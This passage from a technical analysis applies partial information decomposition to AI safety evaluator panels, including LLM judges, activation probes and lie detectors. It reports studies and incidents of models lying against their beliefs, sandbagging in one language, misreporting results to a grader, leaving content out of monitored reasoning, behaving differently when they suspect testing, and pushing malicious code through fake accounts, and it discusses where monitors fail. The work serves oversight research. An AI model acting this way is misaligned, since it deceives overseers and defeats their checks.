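Sample size is a more serious problem in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. It uses BROJA to identify steps in a model's reasoning that repeat earlier ones. The sources are the current step and all earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. To obtain a sample, a language model rewrites each problem up to 50 times with different numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts each source and the answer into 10 categories.

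The rule from Lorenz and colleagues would require 4 × 10 × 10² = 4,000 samples for this many categories, 80 times the maximum of 50. If the categories were random, about 60 per cent of the 50 variants would have a combination of source categories that no other variant shared, and each such combination would appear to determine the answer. On a benchmark with human annotations, the method identified redundant steps with 61.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.6 and 48.4 per cent for two simpler methods. So it detects some redundancy, but its values in bits are probably unreliable.

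The study also found correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between its repetition score and reasoning length on a set of school mathematics problems. Some of this correlation results from how the score is defined, because it counts repetitive steps and longer reasoning has more steps to count.

Other PIDs of AI systems use parts of the system or its inputs as sources, and nobody is using these sources to judge whether the system is safe. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses BROJA to study models that combine images and text. Riedl and Rosas describe work that applies a time-based version of PID to pairs of attention heads inside a language model.

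A method can use PID's terms without computing a PID. FlowGuard, a detector of attacks on models that read both images and text, calculates four numbers called redundancy, synergy and two kinds of uniqueness. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* that these are substitutes inspired by PID. FlowGuard compares the model's predictions for its first word when it is given only the text, only the image, or both. "Redundancy" is the similarity of the first two predictions, and "synergy" is the drop in uncertainty when the model is given both. Neither measures information about whether the input is an attack, and the four numbers don't add up to a joint information. FlowGuard may still be a good detector, but its success doesn't show how much synergy text and images have in the PID sense.

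### How far the results carry over to safety panels

As a rough guess from the panel studies, a second LLM judge would add about 0.03 to 0.05 bits of information to the first if both have 30 per cent error rates, the set is balanced and the correlations are like those on MNLI and the toxicity data. More accurate judges, a lower base rate or a different kind of misconduct could change this estimate considerably.

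There is much less evidence on panels that mix different kinds of evaluator. None of these studies measures the error correlation between an LLM judge and a behavioural test or a check of the logs. Gorbett and colleagues compare probes only with other probes, and verdicts only with other verdicts, so their results don't show how often a probe would catch what a judge misses. These studies also provide no evidence about exclusive-or synergy, because all their judges are useful alone.

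A first PID of safety judges would need little new data. The seven judges in C-SafeQA already form 21 pairs. Human labels for a random sample of a few hundred responses would be enough to estimate how much each of the three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* adds to the other two, provided the sample includes enough unsafe responses.

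## Unsafe behaviour that shows only when signals are compared

The judges in those panels all try to detect the same thing, and each is useful alone. Some unsafe properties consist of a relation between two measurements. A model lies when it says something other than what it believes. It underperforms deliberately when it does worse in one condition than in another where it has no reason to hold back. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. In such cases each measurement may provide little information alone, and then most of the information the two provide together must be synergy.

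### Lies on yes-or-no questions

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and lies on 10 per cent of them. The target is whether an answer is a lie, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. One source is the model's statement. The other is its belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a false one. Belief and statement together determine whether the answer is a lie, so the pair always provides all 0.469 bits. How that total divides depends on when the model lies:

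| How the model lies | Belief alone | Statement alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in both directions | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Only towards "yes" | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.469 | 0.282 to 0.361 |
| By always saying "yes" | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |

In the first row, the model believes "yes" as often as "no". It lies one time in ten, whichever answer it states and whichever it believes. Neither source alone changes the probability of a lie, so all the information about lying is synergistic, as in the exclusive-or case.

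In the second row, beliefs are still balanced, but a fifth of the "no" beliefs lead to lies and none of the "yes" beliefs do. As a result, one in six "yes" statements is a lie, while all "no" statements are honest. Each source therefore provides some information alone. Under every non-negative measure, redundancy is between 0 and 0.079 bits, which puts synergy between 0.282 and 0.361 bits.

In the third row, the model lies on exactly the 10 per cent of questions where it believes "no". Belief alone therefore identifies every lie, and there is no synergy, even though the definition of a lie is unchanged. Synergy is likely when a property is defined by comparing signals, but it isn't guaranteed.

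A developer who knows the correct answers can record whether each statement is true instead of whether it is "yes". If the model's beliefs are all correct, every false statement is a lie, and this fact check alone provides all 0.469 bits about whether the model is lying. If only 80 per cent of its beliefs are correct, and it lies equally often whether its belief is right or wrong, most false statements are honest mistakes. The fact check then provides 0.105 bits, and the other 0.364 bits are synergy between the fact check and a record of whether the model's belief is correct.

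Errors in measuring belief quickly reduce the synergy. In the first row, if the belief measure is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, only 0.211 bits remain, and half of the apparent lies are honest answers.

### Tests that compare statements with beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition of lying to 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer, for instance in a press statement. The researchers separately ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer. An LLM judge identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares these answers. If the neutral answers conflict, the example counts as "no belief" and not as a lie.

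The published lie rates are for models that are now old, and range from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). A test of factual accuracy alone would probably have favoured the models that lied more.

Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases. That seems accurate enough for comparing models that lie this often, but not for finding rare lies. If the automatic labelling erred equally often on lies and honest answers, and only 10 per cent of answers were lies, 59 per cent of the answers it marked as lies would be honest.

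Later datasets make the same comparison under different kinds of pressure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on one of these, Liars' Bench. In one setting, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In another, a user states a harmful intention, and the model's choice counts as a lie if it differs from the one it makes under neutral conditions.

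*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, and keeps only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The paper also studies model organisms, which are models trained to have a flaw. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise, and training may have changed its belief or merely taught it a reflex. In seven existing families of model organisms, there was limited evidence that the models held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

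Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models and looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. Some of these models secretly believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing when asked. The researchers checked this belief indirectly, for example with translations into French, where the endings of some words depend on the speaker's gender. The versions built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief in 78 per cent of such tasks. The tasks didn't strictly require the belief, so even a model that held it firmly might score below 100 per cent.

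MASK labels a response as a lie by comparing the model's statement with its belief, so its labels alone can't show that this comparison reveals lies. A PID of belief, statement and label would find synergy because of how the label is defined, just as it would for a majority vote and the individual votes. Testing that claim requires a label from another source, such as a record of what the developers trained the model to conceal.

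### Gaps between conditions

A low score can mean that a model is weak or that it is holding back. Suppose a third of models fail a maths test in both English and French, a third pass both, and a third pass in French but deliberately fail in English. The target is whether a model belongs to the last group. Each score alone provides 0.25 bits about the target, and the two together provide 0.92 bits. These are the same figures as for the coding reports when one combination never occurred. Synergy is between 0.41 and 0.67 bits under every non-negative measure.

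Cooney and colleagues built models of this kind, which underperform on maths questions in English and answer normally in any other language. On 94 per cent of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles, the models reasoned about underperforming. There are only two such models, which is enough to test a detector on individual answers but too few for a decomposition in which each label describes a whole model.

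Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compare a model's answers to each question with and without a hint. They first ask a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches without mentioning the hint in its response, they count the answer as deceptive. Nobody could identify these cases from the hinted transcript alone, because the model might have believed that answer without the hint.

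Sometimes both measurements are in the same record. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. In a few runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's own account made the mark look like a grading error. Comparing that account with the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solution used. This is a real instance of the earlier example in which a report contradicts the log.

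A model's output can also contradict its own reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Claude Mythos Preview significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce output that was misleading relative to its written reasoning. Comparing the two can reveal this only while the reasoning remains informative. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on later AISI tests, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

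### Good conduct and suspicion of a test

Suppose a developer tests a model in many scenarios, and the model would misbehave in half of them if it met them in deployment. In half of the runs, regardless of the scenario, the model suspects a test and behaves well. In the other runs, it acts as it would in deployment. The target is whether the model would misbehave in deployment.

Suspicion alone provides 0 bits because it is unrelated to the target. Conduct alone provides 0.311 bits. Misconduct is conclusive, but a third of the well-behaved runs come from scenarios in which the model would misbehave. Conduct and suspicion together provide 0.5 bits, because the developer can use suspicion to identify which well-behaved runs to disregard. Since suspicion provides nothing alone, the 0.189 bits it adds are synergy under every non-negative measure.

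In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code past a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to apply pressure. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. More runs with good behaviour could not settle the question, because both explanations predict good behaviour.

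AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable appear to be weakening, based on pre-deployment testing. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than expected. One finding, according to 凤凰网, is that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

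Experiments that change a model's awareness of being evaluated give the clearest evidence of how that awareness affects its behaviour. peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) similarly reports that removing awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

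*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) points the opposite way. It compared how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. So a record of what the model thinks the test is for may be a better second signal than a record of whether it suspects a test. A developer who discounted every good result from a suspicious model would also sometimes be wrong.

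A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also hard to measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the model mentions a test, both in evaluations and in deployment, but notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts when asked, and cites work that recovered the distinction from a model's activations with linear probes. Both methods measure an ability that the model may not use in a given run.

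Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 looks for evaluation awareness inside the model and scores whether it shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43 per cent of transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Partial information decomposition would need awareness and behaviour recorded separately for each transcript, whereas Anthropic's score combines them.

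Misconduct is easier to interpret than good conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the incident with the real developer in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The direct answer makes the attacks look worse than they would alone, because it removes the excuse that the model believed its targets were simulated.

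### Whether probes add to text-based judges

A probe could in principle detect a mismatch between a model's belief and its statement without the developer having to compare them, because the model's activations may already reflect both. Information about the mismatch is synergistic between belief and statement, but it would be mostly unique to the probe when the probe is paired with a judge that sees only the statement.

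There is a limit on what activations can add. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that when the transcript settles a fact, the activations carry no more information about it than the transcript does. Writing $T$ for the full transcript and $P$ for a probe's output,

$$I(P;Y|T) = 0$$

in these cases. A probe can still outperform a text judge, but only because the judge reads the transcript imperfectly or sees only part of it. New information is possible when the transcript leaves the matter open. Denamganaï's example is whether a hint caused a model's answer, which requires a second run without the hint to establish. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models tested. Methods that translate activations into text lost most of it.

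Most probes have done poorly in tests on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81 on prompted lies, but 0.52 and 0.65 on model organisms trained to lie. An LLM judge that read the model organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

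These figures don't determine what the better probe would add to the judge. If half the answers are lies and each detector misses lies as often as it raises false alarms, the judge alone provides 0.320 bits of information about whether an answer is a lie, and the probe alone provides 0.066. The probe would add 0.039 bits to the judge if their errors were independent given the label, and nothing if it were a noisy imitation of the judge. If the two never made an error on the same answer, the probe would add 0.19 bits, almost three times what it provides alone.

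Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with larger probes and a training set of 163,016 transcripts. They compared detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. In SHADE-Arena, where an agent pursues a hidden side task alongside its main one, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor had 0.977. In BashArena, another set of agent tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms. Of the steps after the side task began, one probe flagged a share 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the text monitor did for the same agent.

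Some of the probes' lead may arise because the text monitors had access to neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, whereas the activations that probes read can reflect everything in the agent's context. But the probes can't have succeeded merely by detecting an instruction to pursue a side task, because earlier steps from the same runs counted as harmless. Several commercial monitors also did worse than they might have because their providers blocked requests.

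In the same study, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but the denial is true for only one of them. No judge that sees only the final text can tell which, because the transcripts have the same structure once the reasoning is removed. A probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUC of 0.995. Across eight model organisms with hidden goals, the AUC was above 0.90 for five and between 0.81 and 0.83 for two.

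The exception was the model that underperforms on maths in English, at 0.63. The figure rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of that behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal. They found something similar in a model trained to favour one cloud provider when serving enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its false denials to those customers, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. A belief measured in one context may therefore be the wrong one to compare with a statement made in another.

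These results are considerably more favourable than those of Cooney and colleagues, even though seven of the eight lying models come from their study. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a detector can rank answers well and still have a badly placed threshold. Cooney and colleagues' probes had also reached an AUC of 0.75.

Two details limit what the hidden-goal results show about combining signals. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had passed. The monitor is therefore right about every case in the set, so no probe could add anything to it. A simple baseline, the model's own relative probability of admitting or denying the lie, matched the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

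Probes can also fail on particular kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a standard probe on ten datasets. The probe had an AUC of 0.984 on lies in a persuasion game, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. The best single alternative probe raised the average AUC across all ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

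Few studies have directly tested whether probes improve a text-based process. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of past comparisons as mixed. In several, probes matched or beat text monitors, but in one, access to a model's internals did not improve an AI agent that audits other models. That result is the most relevant to a developer who already has a text-based process, because it shows whether access to internals adds anything, rather than which method performs better alone.

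### Synergy, unique information or averaging

The probe's lead in SHADE-Arena is at least partly unique information. If the probe catches 25 percentage points more side-task steps than a text monitor, then at least a quarter of all side-task steps are caught by the probe and missed by the monitor. With equal false-alarm rates, the probe also provides more information, and that lead is unique to it under every non-negative measure. What the monitor adds to the probe is unknown. Even if the monitor caught many steps that the probe missed, BROJA would give it no unique information, because it catches fewer steps overall.

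The results of Natarajan and colleagues suggest a more genuine synergy between text and probe. On the MASK questions, the probe's AUC was 0.374, which means that honest answers tended to get higher scores than lies. A high score therefore points to honesty on those questions but to a lie in the persuasion game. A judge could tell from the text which kind of scenario it was, and so how to interpret the score. If half the answers in each kind of scenario were lies, knowing the kind of scenario would provide no information about lying by itself, so everything it added to the probe's score would be synergy.

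Averaging is perhaps the most common explanation for synergy. A probe and a judge may respond to the same signs of deception and do better together only because their errors differ, as with judges A and B. That gain would still count as synergy under BROJA, even though it doesn't come from comparing the two signals.

Separating these explanations requires both detectors' verdicts on the same answers, and labels that come from neither detector. Two yes/no verdicts and a label marking each answer as a lie or not give a table of eight counts. A clearly negative co-information after bias correction would establish synergy, while a positive one would leave averaging as a plausible explanation. At a 10 per cent lie rate, the stricter sample-size rule would require about 160 independent answers, including 16 lies.

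A second experiment could show why a probe catches lies that a text judge misses. The developer would also give the judge the model's answer to the same question under neutral conditions. If the judge then caught those lies, the probe's advantage had come from information that the judge could get by comparing the two answers. If the judge still missed some, either the model's activations contain information that the neutral answer doesn't capture, or the judge failed to use the information it had.

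The main obstacle to decomposing suspicion and conduct is getting the label, because a developer rarely knows how a model would have acted in the same situation if it were not a test. Hsu and Arnesen come closest by matching tests with comparable production decisions, but their comparison gives success rates for groups of cases, and a decomposition needs a label for each case.

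## Choosing evaluators and what happens when one fails

A developer who already has one evaluator needs to know how much information a second would add. This is the second evaluator's conditional mutual information given the first, which equals its unique information plus the synergy. Van Santen and colleagues point out that this holds in every two-source PID, so the developer doesn't have to choose a redundancy measure first. Judge B adds 0.211 bits to judge A, however a PID divides them between unique information and synergy.

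*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2021) recommends the same quantity for choosing the inputs of a predictive model. Ranking candidates by the information each provides alone rewards redundancy and overlooks synergy, because the two criteria differ by the co-information. In the earlier example of a model that sometimes suspects a test, a record of its suspicion provides 0 bits alone but adds 0.189 bits to a record of its conduct, whereas a duplicate record of its conduct provides 0.311 bits alone but adds nothing.

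Wollstadt and colleagues select inputs one at a time, each time adding the one with the largest conditional mutual information given those already chosen. The search stops when the best remaining gain is no larger than chance could produce. A final pass removes inputs that later additions made unnecessary. The search can fail at the first step, which uses ordinary mutual information because there are no chosen inputs to condition on. If the only useful evaluators form an exclusive-or pair, neither looks useful alone and the search ends with an empty panel. Testing all pairs at the first step would fix this, and ten evaluators form only 45 pairs.

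Wollstadt and colleagues calculate a PID only after the selection, to describe why each input helped. That seems the right order for evaluators too. A developer can use a PID to see that a probe and a judge overlap on one kind of misconduct and complement each other on another, which a single total would hide. But Wollstadt and colleagues expect different PID measures to give qualitatively similar results, and judges A and B are a clear counterexample.

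Developers rarely need the finer split to answer practical questions. They can judge whether the probe could replace the judge by comparing what each provides alone, and decide whether to run both by measuring what each adds to the other. They can also skip information theory and measure how many unsafe transcripts each combination catches at a tolerable number of false alarms, using transcripts they didn't use to choose the panel. Those detection rates are easier to explain and closer to what developers care about.

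### More information without fewer errors

On the balanced set, judge B adds 0.211 bits of information to judge A's verdict, but no rule for combining their verdicts has an error rate below the 10 per cent that A has alone. In every 100 transcripts, both judges are wrong on 1 and they disagree on 18. Each judge is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so any rule gets 9 of those 18 wrong on average.

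The same is true however their errors overlap. The last two columns of the table assume that a human reviewer settles every disagreement correctly.

| Both wrong, per 100 transcripts | Added by B (bits) | Lowest error rate without review | Sent to review | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.211 | 10% | 18 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.269 | 10% | 20 | 0 |

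Knowing which transcripts are doubtful helps only if the developer can act on it. If the judges' errors are independent, reviewing the 18 doubtful transcripts leaves one error. If the developer had only judge A and reviewed 18 transcripts at random, about 8 errors would remain.

A third judge of the same kind adds only 0.120 bits, less than the second judge, B, but a fully automatic system needs it to break ties. A majority vote of the three is wrong on 2.8 per cent of transcripts.

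An evaluator that provides more information can have a higher error rate than one that provides less, as *A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection* (2014) points out. The earlier high-threshold judge, which catches half of the unsafe transcripts and raises no false alarms, provides 0.311 bits and is wrong on 25 per cent of the balanced set. A judge that is wrong on 20 per cent of both the safe and the unsafe transcripts provides 0.28 bits.

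*Feature Selection via Mutual Information* (2019) proves a bound on how much discarding inputs can raise the lowest achievable error rate. For evaluators, the rise is at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the conditional mutual information of the discarded evaluators in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). Discarding an evaluator that adds no information therefore does not raise this error rate. Otherwise the bound is too loose to help. For judge B, it allows a rise of 54 percentage points, when the actual rise is zero. It would guarantee a rise of less than one point only if B added less than 0.0001 bits, which no realistic evaluation set could establish.

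Reviewing disagreements also misses errors that evaluators share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a specialised judging model. A panel of three stronger LLM judges also gave verdicts on 83 of Jev's confident errors, and the panel's median verdict repeated Jev's wrong answer on 82 of them. A system that accepts confident verdicts and escalates the rest, as in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), would let such errors through, and a second opinion from the panel would have caught almost none. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the reference labels. To check for such mistakes, *JEV-as-a-Judge* had a person re-examine items that both of its judges got wrong, as well as those on which they disagreed.

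### Misses and false alarms

Error rates treat a missed case of sabotage and a false alarm as equally bad, which is especially misleading when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose judges A and B read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are unsafe. Both flag 81 of the unsafe transcripts, only one flags 18, and neither flags the last one. Of the 9,900 safe transcripts, both flag 99, only one flags 1,782, and neither flags 8,019. Even among transcripts that both judges flag, only 45 per cent are unsafe, so ignoring both judges and passing every transcript gives the lowest error rate.

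The next table instead counts costs, with one false alarm as the unit, and uses the cheapest rule in each case.

| Cost of a miss | Judge A alone | Both judges | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 (pass everything) | 289 (flag if both do) | 711 |
| 50 | 1,490 (follow A) | 1,049 (flag if both do) | 441 |
| 99 | 1,980 (follow A) | 1,980 (either rule) | 0 |
| 200 | 2,990 (follow A) | 2,081 (flag if either does) | 909 |

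B adds about 0.022 bits per transcript in every row, but the saving from using it ranges from zero to more than 900 false alarms. It saves nothing when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because that ratio exactly offsets the rarity of unsafe transcripts and recreates the balanced case. To decide whether to add another judge, a developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

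Real judges often err much more in one direction than the other. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect human rights violations in responses. One judge, Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false alarm with one prompt, 20 with another, and about five when the prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations under every prompt. Since the examples mostly moved the judges' thresholds, a developer whose judge misses too many violations should probably try a different prompt before paying for a second judge.

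### Choosing from a larger pool

The simplest way to form a panel of $k$ judges is to take the $k$ most accurate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that this is best when the models' errors are independent. The proof relies on garbling, which here means that anyone with the verdicts of the top $k$ could imitate any other panel of that size by adding noise to them.

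The result requires each judge to have the same error rate on both labels, which the judges in *UDHRBench* do not. Without that condition, accuracy can be a very poor measure of how much information a judge provides. If 1 per cent of transcripts are unsafe, a judge that passes every transcript is 99 per cent accurate but provides no information about which ones are unsafe.

For correlated errors, Turkmen and colleagues split the gain from a new judge $j$ into three terms:

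$$I(Y;X_j|X_S) = I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S)$$

where $X_S$ stands for the verdicts of the existing panel, and $E_j$ and $E_S$ record which verdicts are wrong. The terms are the new judge's own information, the overlap between its verdicts and the panel's, and the dependence between their errors. (If errors depend on the label, there is also a correction term.) For judges A and B, the sum is 0.531 − 0.320 + 0 = 0.211 bits.

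They comment that correlated errors can be beneficial, because the last term has a positive sign. But dependence between errors helps only when that term is larger than the overlap that comes with it, for instance when the judges avoid each other's mistakes. If B always made the same errors as A, the last term would reach its maximum of 0.469 bits, but the overlap would rise to a full bit and B would add nothing.

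At each step, the selection method adds the model with the largest estimated gain. In the main test, 12 language models answered 8,366 true/false questions made from a medical exam dataset. The panel was chosen using 80 per cent of the questions and tested on the rest. A second test used 13 models and 10,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

| Panel | Test error, medical questions | Test error, MMLU |
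|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 16.3% (5 models) | 14.1% (6 models) |
| Most accurate models | 17.0% (5 models) | 14.9% (6 models) |
| Best single model, in one run | 16.9% | 15.0% |

On the medical questions, greedy selection chose models from four developers, while the accuracy ranking ranked four OpenAI models consecutively. A version of greedy selection that penalised overlapping verdicts but ignored the dependence between errors added weak models too early, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3 per cent.

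The gains over the accuracy ranking are consistent but small. Judging by the single-model figures, a panel of the most accurate models was hardly better than its best member, and even the greedy panels gained less than one percentage point while using five or six times as many queries.

Using all 13 models on MMLU raised the error rate to about 17 per cent. The combining rule looks up how often each pattern of verdicts occurred with each label, and 13 yes/no verdicts can form 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 items available for learning them. A larger panel can therefore do worse because there is too little data to learn what its verdict patterns indicate. Asking one judge repeatedly is an especially poor way to enlarge a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from Qwen3 models on one benchmark,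 and finds that mixing model families under a shared prompt doesn't make errors independent.

### Limits that more judges cannot remove

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of correlated judges. They give each judge a hidden score on every item, made up of a shared part, which represents how hard the item is, and a private part. The judge errs when its score falls below a threshold. Adding judges averages out the private parts, but on items hard enough to mislead most judges the majority stays wrong. With accuracy $\alpha$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between hidden scores, the error rate approaches

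$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 70 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the floor is about 23 per cent, so an infinite panel would remove less than a quarter of a single judge's errors.

This formula uses the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between errors. For judges with 70 per cent accuracy, a hidden-score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.32. At the average error correlation that Kohli measured on MNLI, the floor would be about 25 per cent.

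Real panels may do worse than this model implies. Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the important number is the share of items that every model gets wrong, because no vote or routing rule that returns one of the models' answers can get those items right. Pairwise correlations don't determine that share for three or more models.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), whereas a hidden-score model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. In random subsets of the models, the gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the size of the subset. This may explain why Turkmen and colleagues found a good fit with only 12 models, although the tasks also differed.

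The format of the task also mattered. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed the same question, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. Yes/no safety verdicts resemble multiple choice because the options are fixed, but a judge that has to notice a problem in a long transcript without being prompted may be closer to the open-ended case.

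For a safety panel, the equivalent number is the share of unsafe transcripts that every evaluator passes. A developer should measure this share directly instead of inferring it from pairwise figures.

### When an evaluator stops working

If judge B becomes unavailable, the developer loses B's unique information and the synergistic information, but keeps the redundant information and A's unique information. In the coding example, the reports and the test log reveal false reports only when combined, so the developer loses the whole bit if either record is missing.

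Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment on language models in which disabling the most synergistic attention heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling the most redundant ones. This supports the idea that synergy is fragile, although the experiment tested components inside a model, not a panel of evaluators.

The more often evaluators fail, the more fragility should count against a synergistic pair. Suppose a developer could monitor the same balanced property either with an exclusive-or pair, which provides 1 bit together but none individually, or with judges A and B, which provide 0.742 bits together and 0.531 bits individually. If each evaluator is independently unavailable a fraction $f$ of the time, and the developer can tell when it is, the exclusive-or pair provides more information on average as long as $f$ is below about 20 per cent. Most evaluators should be more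 reliable than that, so occasional outages are a weak reason to avoid synergy.

The risk that an evaluator fails is a weak reason to prefer duplicates, because a different judge of equal accuracy is just as good a backup. If judge A fails, either an exact copy of A or judge B leaves the developer with 0.531 bits of information. While both judges work, B also adds 0.211 bits, whereas the copy would add nothing. A cheap copy on separate hardware may still be worthwhile.

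Milzman (2024), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Information from a Source Failure Perspective*, builds a redundancy measure around source failure. In one example, a guest, invited or uninvited, enters a building through one of two doors, each watched by a camera. The camera that sees the guest identifies them perfectly, while the other shows an empty doorway. Each camera provides half a bit on average, and together they provide 1 bit. $I_{\min}$ and BROJA both give half a bit of redundancy, but if the camera that saw the guest fails, the other provides no information about whether the guest was invited.

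Milzman's redundancy is the information guaranteed to survive when at least one source works on each occasion, even if failures come at the worst possible moments. For the cameras it is zero. For judges A and B, the worst failures remove the correct verdict whenever the two disagree. The remaining verdict is then wrong 19 per cent of the time and provides 0.299 bits. This is less than the judges' co-information of 0.320 bits, so the corresponding synergy is slightly negative and the measure is not a non-negative PID. The 0.299 bits can still be read as the minimum information left when at least one judge works on each occasion.

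The measure extends to any number of failures. The table applies it to judges with independent 10 per cent error rates and compares it with ordinary outages.

| Failures | Two judges (bits) | Three judges (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742 | 0.862 |
| One judge out of action throughout | 0.531 | 0.742 |
| One verdict lost per transcript, at worst | 0.299 | 0.584 |
| Two verdicts lost per transcript, at worst | 0 | 0.157 |

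Three judges provide more information than one working judge, even if every transcript loses the judge whose absence does the most damage. The third judge therefore contributes more to resilience than you would expect from the 0.120 bits it adds to an intact panel.

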